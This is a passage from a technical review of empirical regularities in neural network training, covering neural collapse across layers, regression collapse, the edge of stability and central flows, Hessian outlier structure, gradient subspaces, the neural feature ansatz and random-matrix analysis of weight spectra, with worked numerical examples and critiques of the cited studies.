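The feature lengths differed tenfold at first but ended up nearly the same, and the differences in timing were within the variation between seeds. Rupa calls the final length a *feature-norm threshold*, but concludes from this experiment that reaching it does not cause collapse. Feature length and within-class variance both move towards values that the loss and weight decay determine. In all 12 runs checked, the feature length passed its final value before the variance ratio reached the cutoff, by 75 epochs on average. However, Rupa found that feature length gave no earlier warning than the training loss or the other quantities tested.

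Squared error explains why the vectors have a preferred length. Its target for the correct logit is 1, so at collapse with ten classes, the length of a classifier weight vector times the length of a feature vector should be about 0.9. Weight decay favors equal lengths, so each should be about √0.9, or 0.95. This is close to the measured values and hardly depends on the strength of the decay. Cross-entropy has no such target, so the result may not carry over to networks trained with cross-entropy alone.

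Weight decay mainly affected when collapse occurred. Collapse took 380 epochs at a decay of 0.00001 and 290 at 0.00005, but at 0.0005 none of the three seeds reached the cutoff. Increasing the layer width from 128 to 1,024 neurons also sped up collapse, from 383 epochs to 257.

Rupa also reports that networks of intermediate depth collapse fastest, but the evidence for this is weak. Networks with two and three hidden layers took 273 and 250 epochs to reach a cutoff of 0.05, and those with five and seven took 297 and 340 to reach a stricter cutoff of 0.01. The difference between two and three layers is smaller than the variation between seeds, and the shallow and deep networks can't be compared because their cutoffs differ.

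The calculation for the preferred length does not cover every architecture. A ResNet-20 collapsed at a feature length of 1.52 on CIFAR-10 but 5.87 on MNIST. Training it on MNIST with Adam instead of SGD raised the length to 7.47, compared with 1.10 for the fully connected network with Adam, so the choice of optimizer does not explain the gap between the two networks. Rupa suspects that the gap comes from the ResNet's residual connections and batch normalization, which rescales each neuron's activations during training, but has not tested networks without them.

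## Measurements layer by layer

Neural collapse concerns the last hidden layer, but the images of a class start out scattered at the input and come together as they pass through the network. Researchers can follow this process by computing the same statistics at every layer. In some networks, each layer tightens the classes by about the same factor. In others, most of the tightening happens near the input or near the output, depending partly on the amount of noise in training.

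### A constant factor per layer

He and Su (2022), in *A Law of Data Separation in Deep Learning*, measure how poorly the classes are separated at layer l by

D_l = Tr(Σ_W Σ_B†)

where both covariance matrices come from the activations of layer l. This is the NC1 statistic of Papyan and colleagues without the division by C. The law is that

D_l ≈ ρ^l · D_0

where D_0 is the value for the raw pixels and ρ is a constant between 0 and 1. A plot of log D against the layer number is then a straight line.

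In a 20-layer network trained with Adam on FashionMNIST, ρ was 0.818, so each layer removes about 18% of the D left by the previous one. If D is 100 for the raw images, it falls to 81.8 after one layer, 66.9 after two, 13.4 after ten and 2.2 after 19, just before the classifier. D halves about every three and a half layers, and the reduction per layer shrinks from 18 at the first layer to 0.5 at the nineteenth.

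He and Su suggest that reducing D by the same factor in every layer makes a network robust. Suppose two layers together reduce D to 1% of its value, each multiplying it by 0.1. If a disturbance of the weights adds 0.01 to both factors, the final D is 21% higher. With factors of 0.5 and 0.02, the same disturbance raises it by 53%. The argument assumes that the disturbance adds the same amount to every factor, which He and Su concede is improbable. If it changed every factor by the same percentage, it would make no difference how the layers divided the reduction.

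### How well the law fits

The main experiments used small networks with 4, 8 or 20 fully connected layers, most of them 100 neurons wide. The training set was 1,000 FashionMNIST images shrunk to 10 × 10 pixels. Across these depths and three optimizers, the correlation between log D and the layer number was between −0.997 and −1.000. The pattern also appeared on CIFAR-10, on data with classes of unequal size, and in the convolutional networks AlexNet and VGG. In small ResNets and a DenseNet, it held from block to block rather than from layer to layer.

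The law does not hold at initialization, when D may rise from one layer to the next. During training, the layers near the input improve first and the later ones improve afterward. In a 20-layer network, the correlation had reached −0.996 by epoch 100, while D in the last hidden layer didn't settle until after epoch 400. The even division therefore appears well before neural collapse is complete.

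Without batch normalization, the law is often unclear even in networks that train well. It is also less accurate in a ResNet-18, and it holds only roughly for test images. He and Su did not find the law in BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words, after fine-tuning it to classify sentences by sentiment.

The reported fits also make the law look somewhat better than it is. For each optimizer, He and Su tried five or seven learning rates and kept the network that followed the law best. Correlation is also a lenient test. If the drop in log D grows steadily through an 8-layer network until the last drop is three times the first, the correlation is still −0.986. He and Su also trained the two halves of a 20-layer network separately, freezing one half while training the other. They present the result as a violation of the law, but its correlation was −0.971.

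### Collapse before the last layer, and the tunnel

Rangamani, Lindegaard and colleagues (2023), in *Feature learning in deep classifiers through Intermediate Neural Collapse*, found that within-class variance shrinks with depth relative to between-class variance. In the top layers, the class means lie mainly in the directions that the layer's weight matrix amplifies most, which resembles NC3.

In other measurements, the layers do not contribute equally. In *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks*, Parker, Onal and colleagues (2023) trained a fully connected network with layers of 4,096 neurons, a VGG-11 and a ResNet-18 on five image datasets. NC1 fell steadily through the early layers and then leveled off, while the angles between class means kept improving up to the last layer. For MNIST and SVHN, choosing the nearest class mean in an early layer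 gave the same answers as the whole network on the training images. For CIFAR-100, this was true only in the final layers, and NC1 was noisy and did not fall much during training.

Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023), in *The Tunnel Effect*, describe a similar split by measuring accuracy. They trained a *linear probe*, a separate linear classifier, on the activations of each layer. In a VGG-19 trained on CIFAR-10, the probe on the seventh layer reached 95% of the network's final accuracy. Probes reached that level at layer 4 in a 13-layer fully connected network and at layer 20 in a ResNet-34. Masarczyk and colleagues call the layers up to this point the *extractor* and the rest the *tunnel*. Making a fully connected network deeper lengthened only the tunnel. The extractor grew longer with more classes in the training data, but not with more images per class.

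D can keep falling after accuracy has leveled off, so a tunnel does not by itself contradict He and Su's law. In the VGG-19, the classes kept contracting inside the tunnel while their centers moved apart. The number of directions the activations occupied fell to about the number of classes. This drop in rank appeared within the first 75 training steps, whereas tight clusters form only late in training.

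The compression discards information that other tasks could use. When Masarczyk and colleagues trained probes to recognize ten CIFAR-100 classes from the activations of networks trained on CIFAR-10, the best layer was usually the last one before the tunnel. In another experiment, they trained a VGG-19 on five CIFAR-10 classes and then on the other five, and accuracy on the first five fell from 92% to 51%. Retraining only the final classifier on the first five classes raised it to 56% with the tunnel in place, and to 74% with the classifier attached directly to the extractor.

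The network still depends on its tunnel. The tunnel's weights change little during training, but resetting them to their starting values greatly reduced accuracy. The evidence covers only image classification, and tunnels were shorter in ResNets than in VGGs or fully connected networks.

### Springs, friction and noise

*The Law of Parsimony in Gradient Descent for Learning Deep Linear Networks* (2023) proves that class separation in deep linear networks improves at least geometrically from layer to layer, under conditions that include balanced weights. *Spring-block theory of feature learning in deep neural networks* (Shi, Pan and Dokmanić, 2024) investigates why the improvement in nonlinear networks is sometimes spread evenly across layers and sometimes not.

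They trained networks with seven hidden layers on 2,560 MNIST images and averaged ten runs per setting. To vary the nonlinearity, they multiplied negative inputs to each neuron by a slope between 0, which gives ReLU, and 1, which makes the network linear. They varied the noise by corrupting the data and labels, raising the learning rate, using smaller batches, and applying dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. They measured separation as log(Tr(Σ_W)/Tr(Σ_B)).

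With strong nonlinearity and little noise, the later layers did most of the separating. More noise evened out the layers' contributions, and with still more, the early layers did most of the separating. All four kinds of noise had this effect. The even division therefore occurs at an intermediate noise level. Since the learning rate controls the noise, He and Su would tend to pick out this level by selecting the best-fitting learning rate.

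Shi and colleagues reproduce the pattern with a chain of blocks joined by springs, attached to a wall at one end and pulled at the other. Each spring represents a layer, and its stretch represents that layer's contribution to separating the classes. Friction represents nonlinearity, and random shaking represents noise.

Let d_l be the stretch of spring l and k the stiffness of all the springs. The springs on either side of a block pull it in opposite directions, so the net force on it is k(d_{l+1} − d_l). Without friction, the blocks move until all the springs have the same stretch. Friction of strength μ_f against forward movement stops them earlier, when

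d_{l+1} − d_l = μ_f / k

Each block absorbs part of the pull, so the springs nearest the wall stretch least. Shaking also moves the blocks backward, which brings in the friction μ_b against backward movement. When the shaking is strong, the difference between neighboring springs becomes approximately

d_{l+1} − d_l = (μ_f − μ_b) / 2k

The table applies these formulas to four springs with a total stretch of 4, a stiffness of 1 and, except in the first row, μ_f = 0.2.

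| Condition | Spring 1 (at the wall) | Spring 2 | Spring 3 | Spring 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No friction, no noise | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Friction, no noise | 0.70 | 0.90 | 1.10 | 1.30 |
| Strong noise, μ_b = 0.2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Strong noise, μ_b = 0.4 | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.95 | 0.85 |

The model matches the networks' behavior only if backward friction is stronger than forward friction. Shi and colleagues justify this by noting that noise accumulates as activations pass through the network, so the gradients are noisiest in the last layers. This is an analogy, not a derivation from a network's equations. They also chose the friction and noise values to make the curves look alike, so the model can't predict which learning rate will divide the work evenly.

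Some networks do not follow this pattern. With larger training sets, the curves were more often wavy. In a 20-layer network, separation stopped improving or got worse between layers 14 and 18. Test accuracy was usually highest where the division among layers was most even, but the differences could be small. In single runs at three learning rates, accuracy was 91.9% with late layers dominating, 92.5% with the most even division and 90.0% with early layers dominating. On CIFAR-10, when the learning rate was the source of noise, the best networks relied slightly more on their later layers.

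### A similar law for next-token prediction

He and Su (2024), in *A Law of Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, report an even division in language models too, but with a different measure. A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Each token has a number in the model's vocabulary. He and Su fit a linear regression that predicts the number of the next token from the activations of one layer. The *prediction residual* (PR) is the share of the variance in these numbers that the regression leaves unexplained. The law is

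PR_l ≈ ρ^(l−1) · PR_1

The tests covered GPT-1, GPT-2, three generations of Llama, Mistral 7B and several phi models, as well as RWKV and Mamba, which do not use the standard transformer design. The models ranged from 117 million to 14 billion parameters. The correlations between log PR and the layer number were all about −0.98 or stronger, and fine-tuning for chat made little difference. In Pythia-1B, PR could rise with depth at initialization, and the law became visible after about 8,000 of 143,000 training steps.

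For GPT-1, ρ was about 0.993, so the unexplained share falls by only about 7% over the model's 12 layers. In such a narrow range, a decrease by a constant factor per layer is almost indistinguishable from a decrease by a constant amount per layer.

The use of vocabulary numbers as the target is a more serious problem. These numbers are labels, so confusing two synonyms counts as a larger error than confusing two unrelated tokens if the synonyms' numbers are further apart. When He and Su shuffled the numbering, PR still tended to fall with depth, but the law was no longer clear. They suggest that the usual procedure for building a vocabulary produces a meaningful order. Since that procedure tends to add common tokens first, the regression may partly measure how common the next token is.

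The law was also unclear when they used D instead of PR, or when the test text was unsuitable. For each model, they normally reported the result from whichever of eight text collections gave the strongest correlation. BERT and the similar RoBERTa followed the law noisily, and only when the regression predicted masked tokens, as the models were trained to do. T5, which learns to restore missing stretches of text, did not follow it at all.

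He and Su's conclusion that every layer matters equally for prediction holds only for their measure. *Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models* (2025) applies a model's final readout to its intermediate layers. The correct token emerges roughly in the middle layers, and later layers mainly raise its probability.

### Regression

Many networks predict continuous quantities and have no classes to collapse. Rangamani and Unal (2026), in *Deep Neural Regression Collapse*, adapt the four properties to such networks. If the network must predict t numbers, a layer has collapsed when

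- almost all the variance of its activations lies in t directions
- the activations vary in the same pattern as the targets
- the layer's weights mainly read out those t directions
- a linear function of the activations predicts the targets about as well as the whole network does

Activations then vary with the targets instead of gathering at a few points. Classification is a special case. When the classes are the same size, the covariance of the class labels is proportional to I − J/C, the same matrix that produces the simplex in the unconstrained features model.

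Rangamani and Unal found all four properties in several layers near the output. Their networks included a ResNet-18 that predicts speed and steering angle from driving images, a ResNet-34 that estimates age from faces, and fully connected networks that imitate the control of simulated robots. When the targets were redundant, the activations in the collapsed layers occupied fewer directions than there were targets. For example, the targets in one dataset are four runtime measurements of the same computation, which are so closely correlated that they amount to one quantity, and the activations occupied about one direction.

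Weight decay was necessary for collapse in these experiments. On the driving images, a decay of 0.005 produced collapse, while decays of 0.0005 or less gave a low loss but left too much variance outside the target directions and left the weights poorly aligned with the activations. In a synthetic task, a decay of 0.001 produced collapsed layers but worse predictions. Rangamani and Unal also note that the spring-block model describes how well each layer separates the data but does not explain why activations and weights end up with low rank.

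### What remains inside a collapsed class

Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto (2026), in *Topological Neural Collapse*, examined how neurons vary together within a class. For each class, they computed the correlation between every pair of neurons in a layer. They treated the neurons as points in a graph and the sizes of the correlations as the strengths of the links. They summarized each graph by listing the link strengths in the strongest set of links that connects all the neurons without forming a loop. They split the images of each class into two random halves and compared the resulting lists.

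The networks were fully connected, with six hidden layers of 4,096 ReLU neurons, and were trained on four image datasets using squared error and ten seeds. On MNIST, NC1 in the last hidden layer fell from 1.25 to 0.004, while the difference between the two halves of a class grew 81-fold. That difference grew 242-fold on FashionMNIST, 61-fold on CIFAR-10 and 14-fold on CIFAR-100. The distances between the graphs of different classes also ended up very unequal, unlike those between the class means in a simplex, which are all the same.

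Part of the effect comes from neurons that output zero for every image of a class. At the end of training, such neurons made up 24 to 56% of the last hidden layer for an average class, and most of them were active for other classes. After Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto removed the neurons that output zero for every image in at least a fifth of the classes, the difference between halves still grew 63-fold, 217-fold and 47-fold on the three ten-class datasets. On CIFAR-100, only 161 neurons remained, too few for a reliable result.

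These findings don't contradict NC1, because correlations don't depend on scale. If every deviation from a class mean shrinks a thousandfold, NC1 falls a millionfold and all the correlations stay the same. The correlations can also become unstable when neurons are almost always silent. Suppose two neurons respond to the same image in a class of 5,000 and to no others. Their correlation is 1 in the half that contains this image. In the other half it is undefined, and Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto count it as 0. Their correction removes only neurons that are completely silent for some classes, so such rare responses could explain part of the remaining growth. They have not tested nonlinearities that never output exact zeros.

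The result limits the sense in which a collapsed network is simple. The class means are enough to reproduce the network's decisions on its training images, but they don't describe how activations vary within a class. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, found that this variation can depend strongly on the structure of the input data, which the simplex leaves out.

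## Measurements of weights and of the loss surface

Besides the regularities in activations measured so far, training produces regularities in the weights and in the loss surface, which is the loss as a function of all the weights. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, describes how this surface curves at a given point. Each of its eigenvectors is a direction in weight space, and the matching eigenvalue is the curvature along that direction. The largest eigenvalue is called the *sharpness*.

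### The edge of stability

The learning rate limits how much curvature gradient descent can tolerate. Take a loss with a single weight x and sharpness S:

L(x) = ½Sx²

The gradient is Sx, so one step with learning rate η gives

x_new = (1 − ηS)x

The weight x approaches the minimum at zero only if the factor 1 − ηS lies between −1 and 1, which requires S < 2/η. For a learning rate of 0.02, the limit is 100. At S = 90 the factor is −0.8, so x changes sign at every step but shrinks in magnitude. At S = 110 the factor is −1.2, and a starting value of 0.01 grows in magnitude to about 91 in 50 steps. In a quadratic loss with many weights, each eigenvector behaves like a separate copy of this example, so one eigenvalue above 2/η makes training diverge.

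Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, trained networks with full-batch gradient descent, which uses the whole training set at every step. The sharpness kept rising until it reached the limit, 2/η, then stayed at or just above it. They call the rise *progressive sharpening* and the plateau the *edge of stability*. On the plateau, the loss goes up and down from step to step but falls in the long run. This was unexpected, because the limit implied that the sharpness would stay below it whenever training succeeded.

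In one run, a fully connected network trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images at a learning rate of 0.01. When the sharpness reached 200, the weights began to swing back and forth along the sharpest direction, and about 215 steps later the loss spiked before continuing to fall. In another run, Cohen and colleagues cut the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300 after 6,000 steps. The sharpness immediately started rising again and stopped at the new limit, so the learning rate, not the data, determines where it levels off.

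The pattern appeared in eleven fully connected and convolutional networks with both cross-entropy and squared error, in networks with batch normalization, and in a small transformer trained on text. With momentum β, the limit for a quadratic loss becomes (2 + 2β)/η, which is 190 for β = 0.9 and η = 0.02. Sharpness in networks trained with momentum leveled off at this limit.

Training can avoid the edge, but it is then very slow. When a VGG with batch normalization trained on CIFAR-10 in nearly infinitesimal steps, its sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. Staying below the limit throughout would require a learning rate under 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps. At a learning rate of 0.16, where the limit is only 12.5, the same network finished training in 329 steps.

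In these networks, the sharpness at initialization is far below the plateau it later reaches. Stability alone does not explain why the sharpness ends up so close to the limit of 2/η. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, note that gradient descent also avoids diverging at high sharpness in simpler problems such as matrix factorization, but often ends with a larger gap between the sharpness and 2/η.

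Progressive sharpening is weaker in wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks. In the lazy limit of infinite width, the Hessian hardly changes and the sharpness does not rise. With cross-entropy, the sharpness usually drops in the terminal phase of training, when neural collapse develops. The curvature of cross-entropy with respect to the correct logit is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the correct class. This curvature falls from 0.09 at p = 0.9 to 0.001 at p = 0.999.

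### Why the sharpness stops rising

A quadratic approximation of the loss predicts that training diverges when the curvature exceeds the limit, so explaining why it doesn't requires accounting for how the curvature changes. Damian and colleagues (2023) did this by expanding the loss to third order. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) extended their argument to predict the whole path of training.

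Suppose the weights swing by a distance x along the sharpest direction u, around a point w. The gradient they encounter is approximately

∇L(w + xu) ≈ ∇L(w) + xSu + ½x²∇S(w)

The middle term changes sign with x and causes the swinging. The last term always has the same sign, because x² is never negative, so every step also pushes the weights towards lower sharpness. This push gets stronger as the swings get wider, a feedback called *self-stabilization*.

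A loss with two weights is enough to reproduce it:

L(x, y) = ½yx² − cy

Near x = 0, y is the sharpness, and the loss falls as y grows, which imitates progressive sharpening. Each gradient step adds η(c − ½x²) to y. With c = 0.5 and η = 0.02, y rises by 0.01 per step while x is close to zero. Once y passes 100, |x| starts to grow. When |x| reaches 2, y falls by 0.03 per step, and after y drops below 100, the oscillations in x die down. Over a full cycle the changes in y cancel, so x² averages 2c, which is 1 here.

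The *central flow* applies this averaging to whole networks. It leaves out the individual swings and follows the middle of the path:

dw/dt = −η[∇L(w) + ½σ²∇S(w)]

Here σ² is the average squared size of the swings. It is zero while the sharpness is below 2/η. At the limit, if the loss gradient alone would raise the sharpness further, only one value keeps it constant:

σ² = 2⟨∇S, −∇L⟩ / ‖∇S‖²

For the two-weight example this formula also gives 1. If several eigenvalues reach the limit together, a covariance matrix takes the place of σ².

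The derivation is heuristic, but experiments can check its numerical predictions. In a vision transformer trained on part of CIFAR-10 at a learning rate of 0.01, the sharpness reached 200 at about step 2,900. After that, the central flow stayed close to the actual weights, while the path of infinitely small gradient steps drifted away from them. The predicted σ² also matched the measured size of the swings. The loss falls steadily along the central flow, so the short-term rises in the real loss come from the swings.

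In actual training, the sharpness overshoots 2/η when it first reaches that value, and it settles slightly above 2/η once several eigenvalues have reached the limit. The central flow misses both effects because it holds the sharpness exactly at 2/η. *Edge Flow* (2026) adds a separate equation for the size of the swings and reproduces both effects, though the second is too weak. *Rod Flow* (2026) follows gradient descent more closely than the central flow does on a test function of two variables. It is much less clear why the sharpness rises in the first place. Simon and colleagues know of proofs for deep linear networks but of no quantitative explanation for realistic nonlinear ones.

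The 2/η rule strictly holds only for full-batch training. With minibatches, the sharpness doesn't always settle at a fixed value, although larger learning rates and smaller batches keep it lower. *Mini-batch Noise Lowers Sharpness via Dominant-Subspace Fluctuations* attributes the lower sharpness to the same squared term, with random jitter instead of regular swings. Adding the resulting correction to full-batch gradient descent brought its sharpness closer to that of SGD.

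Adam divides each step by the typical size of the gradient, so its limit applies to the curvature divided by that same size. For a quadratic loss without momentum, a learning rate of 0.001 and a typical gradient of 0.01 act like a learning rate of 0.1, so the limit on the undivided curvature is 20. Swings enlarge the gradient, which makes Adam's steps smaller and raises this limit. The central flow for RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum, includes this adjustment and a drift towards flatter regions where larger steps are possible. It also assumes full batches.

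### Hessian outliers and the number of classes

Most of the eigenvalues below the largest one are small and form a continuous *bulk*, while a few *outliers* are much larger and separate from it. Sagun and colleagues noticed in 2016 and 2017 that the number of outliers often equals the number of classes C. Their networks had only thousands of parameters, but researchers later found the same in networks of ordinary size.

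*Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra* (Papyan, 2020) describes a finer division of the spectrum for C classes: one very large outlier, C − 1 smaller ones, C(C − 1) still smaller ones that can merge into a separate small bulk, and the main bulk. For ten classes, the numbers of outliers are 1, 9 and 90.

He explains these numbers by averages of gradients. The Hessian is the sum of two matrices, and the one responsible for the outliers is a weighted average of products ggᵀ. Each g is the gradient that one image would produce if it had a particular label, right or wrong. Like the covariance of features in the second section, this average splits into parts:

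- The overall mean of the gradients occupies a single direction and accounts for the largest outlier.
- The class means, measured from that overall mean, span at most C − 1 directions and account for the next group.
- The means for each combination of a true class and a wrong label number C(C − 1) and account for the third group.
- The variation that remains between images accounts for the bulk.

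To test this, Papyan removed one part at a time, and the matching feature of the spectrum disappeared.

Even an untrained network has class means, because any function of the images does. The counts therefore partly reflect how the data and the loss are organized. *Spectral alignment of stochastic gradient descent for high-dimensional classification tasks* (2023) analyzes a simple classification problem in which the Hessian of a one-layer classifier has this structure from the start, but the second layer of a wide two-layer network acquires it only during training.

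### Whether training happens in a small subspace

The C largest eigenvalues belong to C directions, which together span the *dominant subspace*. For a network with ten classes and a million weights, that is ten directions out of a million. Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018), in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, measured how much of the gradient g lies in it:

f_top = ‖g_top‖² / ‖g‖²

where g_top is the part of g inside the subspace. In a fully connected network on MNIST and in a small convolutional network and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, this fraction started small and quickly rose to nearly 1. After about 100 steps, the subspace itself changed little.

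In more settings, Gur-Ari and colleagues measured the cosine between the gradient g and the Hessian times g, which takes less computation. Random vectors within the dominant subspace would give about 0.87, and random vectors in the whole weight space almost zero. The measured values were between 0.86 and 0.99, including 0.89 with Adam and 0.86 with random labels. A small gradient descent step lowers the loss by about η‖g‖², and nearly all of this decrease seemed to come from the part of the gradient in the dominant subspace. They concluded that learning may take place mostly within these few directions.

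In *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?*, Song, Ahn and Yun (2024) tested the conclusion by changing the updates. They trained three networks with SGD until at least 95% of the gradient's length lay in the dominant subspace, then kept either only the dominant part of each update or only the rest. The loss stopped falling and slowly rose when they kept only the dominant part, but it fell as fast as with full updates when they kept only the rest, which is less than a third of the gradient's length. Training was far from finished at the switch, when accuracy was 53% for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 images and 69% for a transformer that classified sentences.

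They explain the result with a valley that has steep walls and a gently sloping floor:

L(x, y) = ½(1000x² + y²)

At x = 0.01 and y = 0.5, the gradient is (10, 0.5), so 99.9% of its length points along x. But x contributes only 0.05 to the loss, while y contributes 0.125. With a learning rate of 0.0001, each step multiplies x by 0.9 and y by 0.9999. Full-batch gradient descent brings x close to zero within a few dozen steps, and all further progress comes from y. In Song and colleagues' SGD version, half of the examples add 100xy to the loss and half subtract it. At y = 0.5, this noise shifts x by 0.005 in a random direction at every step. The next steps undo the shift, so the gradient keeps pointing mostly along x, but movement in that direction produces no lasting reduction in the loss.

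In real networks, the alignment between the gradient and the dominant subspace disappeared as soon as Song and colleagues switched from SGD to full-batch training with a small learning rate, and it returned when they switched back. Full-batch gradients do align with the dominant subspace at the edge of stability, because the weights oscillate between the walls of the loss valley, but removing that part of the update again did not hurt training.

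Momentum and Adam speed up movement along the floor. Song and colleagues computed the learning rate that plain gradient descent would need to match their progress in each part of the space. The table gives averages over the first 1,000 steps of a transformer trained on full batches, with learning rates of 0.01 for gradient descent and 0.001 for Adam.

| Optimizer | Effective rate, dominant subspace | Effective rate, other directions |
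|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| Gradient descent with momentum | 0.0070 | 0.0828 |
| Adam without momentum | 0.0325 | 0.4672 |
| Adam | 0.0004 | 2.6639 |

Other experiments gave similar results. *BSFA* (2025) separately rescaled the parts of the update inside and outside the dominant subspace, and only rescaling the outside part had a marked effect on training speed. *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD* (2026) repeated the test for a method in which several copies of a network train separately and regularly average their weights. Training stalled or diverged with only the dominant part of the averaged update, but matched normal training with only the rest.

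The dominant directions still matter for stability. Zakarin and Singh (2025), in *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions*, removed them from the updates from the start of training. The sharpness then rose without leveling off, as one would expect if self-stabilization works through swings in these directions. For a fully connected network trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images at a learning rate of 0.01, removing the top 20 directions reduced test accuracy only slightly, to about 38%, compared with 39.7% for SGD. At a learning rate of 0.1, accuracy was only 20 to 33%, compared with 40.8% for SGD. Updates along the dominant directions alone could also lower the loss very early in training, up to about step 50 on MNIST.

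Training may still be possible in a small subspace of another kind. *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024) examines how the final weights change when the starting weights change slightly. In many directions, training passes the change on to the final weights unaltered. Training confined to those directions made no progress with fewer than about 4,000 of them, while about 300 well-chosen other directions were enough.

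### The neural feature ansatz

The first weight matrix W₁ determines which differences between inputs the later layers can see. Radhakrishnan and colleagues proposed in 2024 that after training

W₁ᵀW₁ ∝ G, where G = average of ∇f(x) ∇f(x)ᵀ

This is the *neural feature ansatz*, under which the first layer amplifies the input directions that affect the output, as measured by G, the average gradient outer product from the discussion of collapse. Simon and colleagues call the rule heuristic and inexact, but note that it often predicts the top eigenvectors of W₁ᵀW₁ very well and that similar rules hold in deeper layers.

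For example, a linear network might have two inputs and two hidden neurons. The first neuron receives x₁ and has an output weight of 1, and the second receives x₂ but has an output weight of 0. The network's output is x₁, so G has a 1 for the first input and zeros elsewhere. W₁ᵀW₁ has a 1 for each input, and its cosine with G is 0.71. If the correct answer is x₁ and x₂ is unrelated to it, using x₂ would not reduce the loss, so weight decay shrinks the second neuron's weights. When its input weight has fallen from 1 to 0.1, the cosine is above 0.999.

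Some of the agreement follows from the architecture. By the chain rule,

G = W₁ᵀQW₁

where Q is the average outer product of q(x), the gradient of the output with respect to the first layer's weighted sums. G can therefore contain only directions that W₁ already uses, and with a single hidden neuron the two sides are proportional even before training. In a wide random network they usually differ, because W₁ᵀW₁ treats all input directions nearly equally while the output depends on some more than others.

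In *Feature learning as alignment*, Beaglehole, Mitliagkas and Agarwala (2024) trace the growing correlation to SGD's weight updates. An SGD step on one example adds a multiple of q(x)xᵀ to W₁. In the space of hidden neurons, this change points along q(x), the vector used to build Q, so W₁ and Q become aligned. Beaglehole et al. calculate this effect for early training and prove it in special high-dimensional settings.

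Two other partial explanations concern the end of training. *Formation of Representations in Neural Networks* (2024) assumes that the covariances of the activations have stopped changing. What noisy gradient steps add to them must then balance what weight decay removes, and near a local minimum this aligns activations, gradients and weights. Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025) also start from a balance with weight decay. If the loss gradient for W₁ exactly cancels weight decay of strength λ, multiplying the balance by W₁ᵀ gives

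λW₁ᵀW₁ = −average of e(x) ∇f(x) xᵀ

where e(x) is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output. This exact relation contains ∇f(x) only once, so the ansatz needs further assumptions.

The proportionality fails in at least one solvable case. In a two-layer linear network with balanced weights and several outputs, W₁ᵀW₁ equals the square root of G. If the network multiplies two input directions by 4 and 1, W₁ᵀW₁ has eigenvalues 4 and 1, while G has eigenvalues 16 and 1. The two matrices have the same eigenvectors and a cosine similarity of 0.98, so a high correlation does not show that their eigenvalues are proportional.

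### The random bulk in weight matrices

A weight matrix stretches its input by a different factor in each of several perpendicular directions, and these factors are its singular values. For a large random matrix they follow the *Marchenko–Pastur law*. If X has n rows, p columns and independent entries of variance σ², the law confines the eigenvalues of XᵀX/n to the range between

σ²(1 − √c)² and σ²(1 + √c)², with c = p/n

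as *Structure and Redundancy in Large Language Models* (2026) states it. For a layer of 10,000 neurons with 10,000 weights of ±0.01 each, this puts the singular values between 0 and 2.

*Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices* (2022) found that weight matrices matched the random-matrix law for singular values at initialization. After training, most of the singular values, called the bulk, still followed a modified version of the law with similar parameters, while a few large outliers did not. *Hessian Eigenvectors and Principal Component Analysis of Neural Network Weight Matrices* (2023) cites experiments in which setting the bulk singular values to zero did not reduce accuracy, so the outliers carried nearly everything the network had learned. It also cites evidence that the spacing between neighboring singular values agrees with random-matrix theory.

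The test of agreement in the 2022 study is less strict than it sounds, because the study sets the modified law's lower edge from the smallest measured value and fits its upper edge and variance to the data. A bulk that training had stretched or squeezed somewhat could still agree with the law.

Martin and Mahoney studied many trained networks and reached a different conclusion. *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) uses the Marchenko–Pastur law as a baseline and treats departures from it as strong evidence of structure that training has created. Simon and colleagues cite Martin and Mahoney's 2021 work for heavy-tailed spectra whose statistics correlate with a network's performance. In a heavy-tailed spectrum, large eigenvalues become rarer only gradually. If their density is inversely proportional to the cube of their size, for example, eigenvalues above 10 are a hundredth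 as common as eigenvalues above 1. Because such a spectrum has no sharp edge, dividing it into a random bulk and a few outliers is somewhat arbitrary. Each description may fit some networks, and Papyan notes that some of Martin and Mahoney's own plots contain a bulk with separate outliers.

In language models, how closely the spectrum follows the law depends on the matrix. *Small Singular Values Matter* (2024) averaged the spectra over all blocks of three models and found that the query matrices, which help determine which earlier tokens a token attends to, departed more from the law than the matrices that produce the attention layers' output. It also argues that the largest singular values are not the only important ones. *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention* (2026) uses the law to set a threshold that separates learned outliers from the bulk in attention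 weights, and estimates the noise level from the median squared singular value. A few outliers hardly affect the median, but if training had changed most of the singular values, the estimate would count that change as noise. The study calls the threshold approximate because trained weights are not Gaussian and may have heavy tails.

An outlier need not represent anything useful either. In the 10,000-neuron layer, a single weight of 3 anywhere in the matrix would produce a singular value of about 3.3. Shuffling all the entries tests for this, because it destroys patterns across the matrix but keeps unusually large weights. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) reports outliers that survive shuffling and that appeared just as the networks' test accuracy collapsed late in training.

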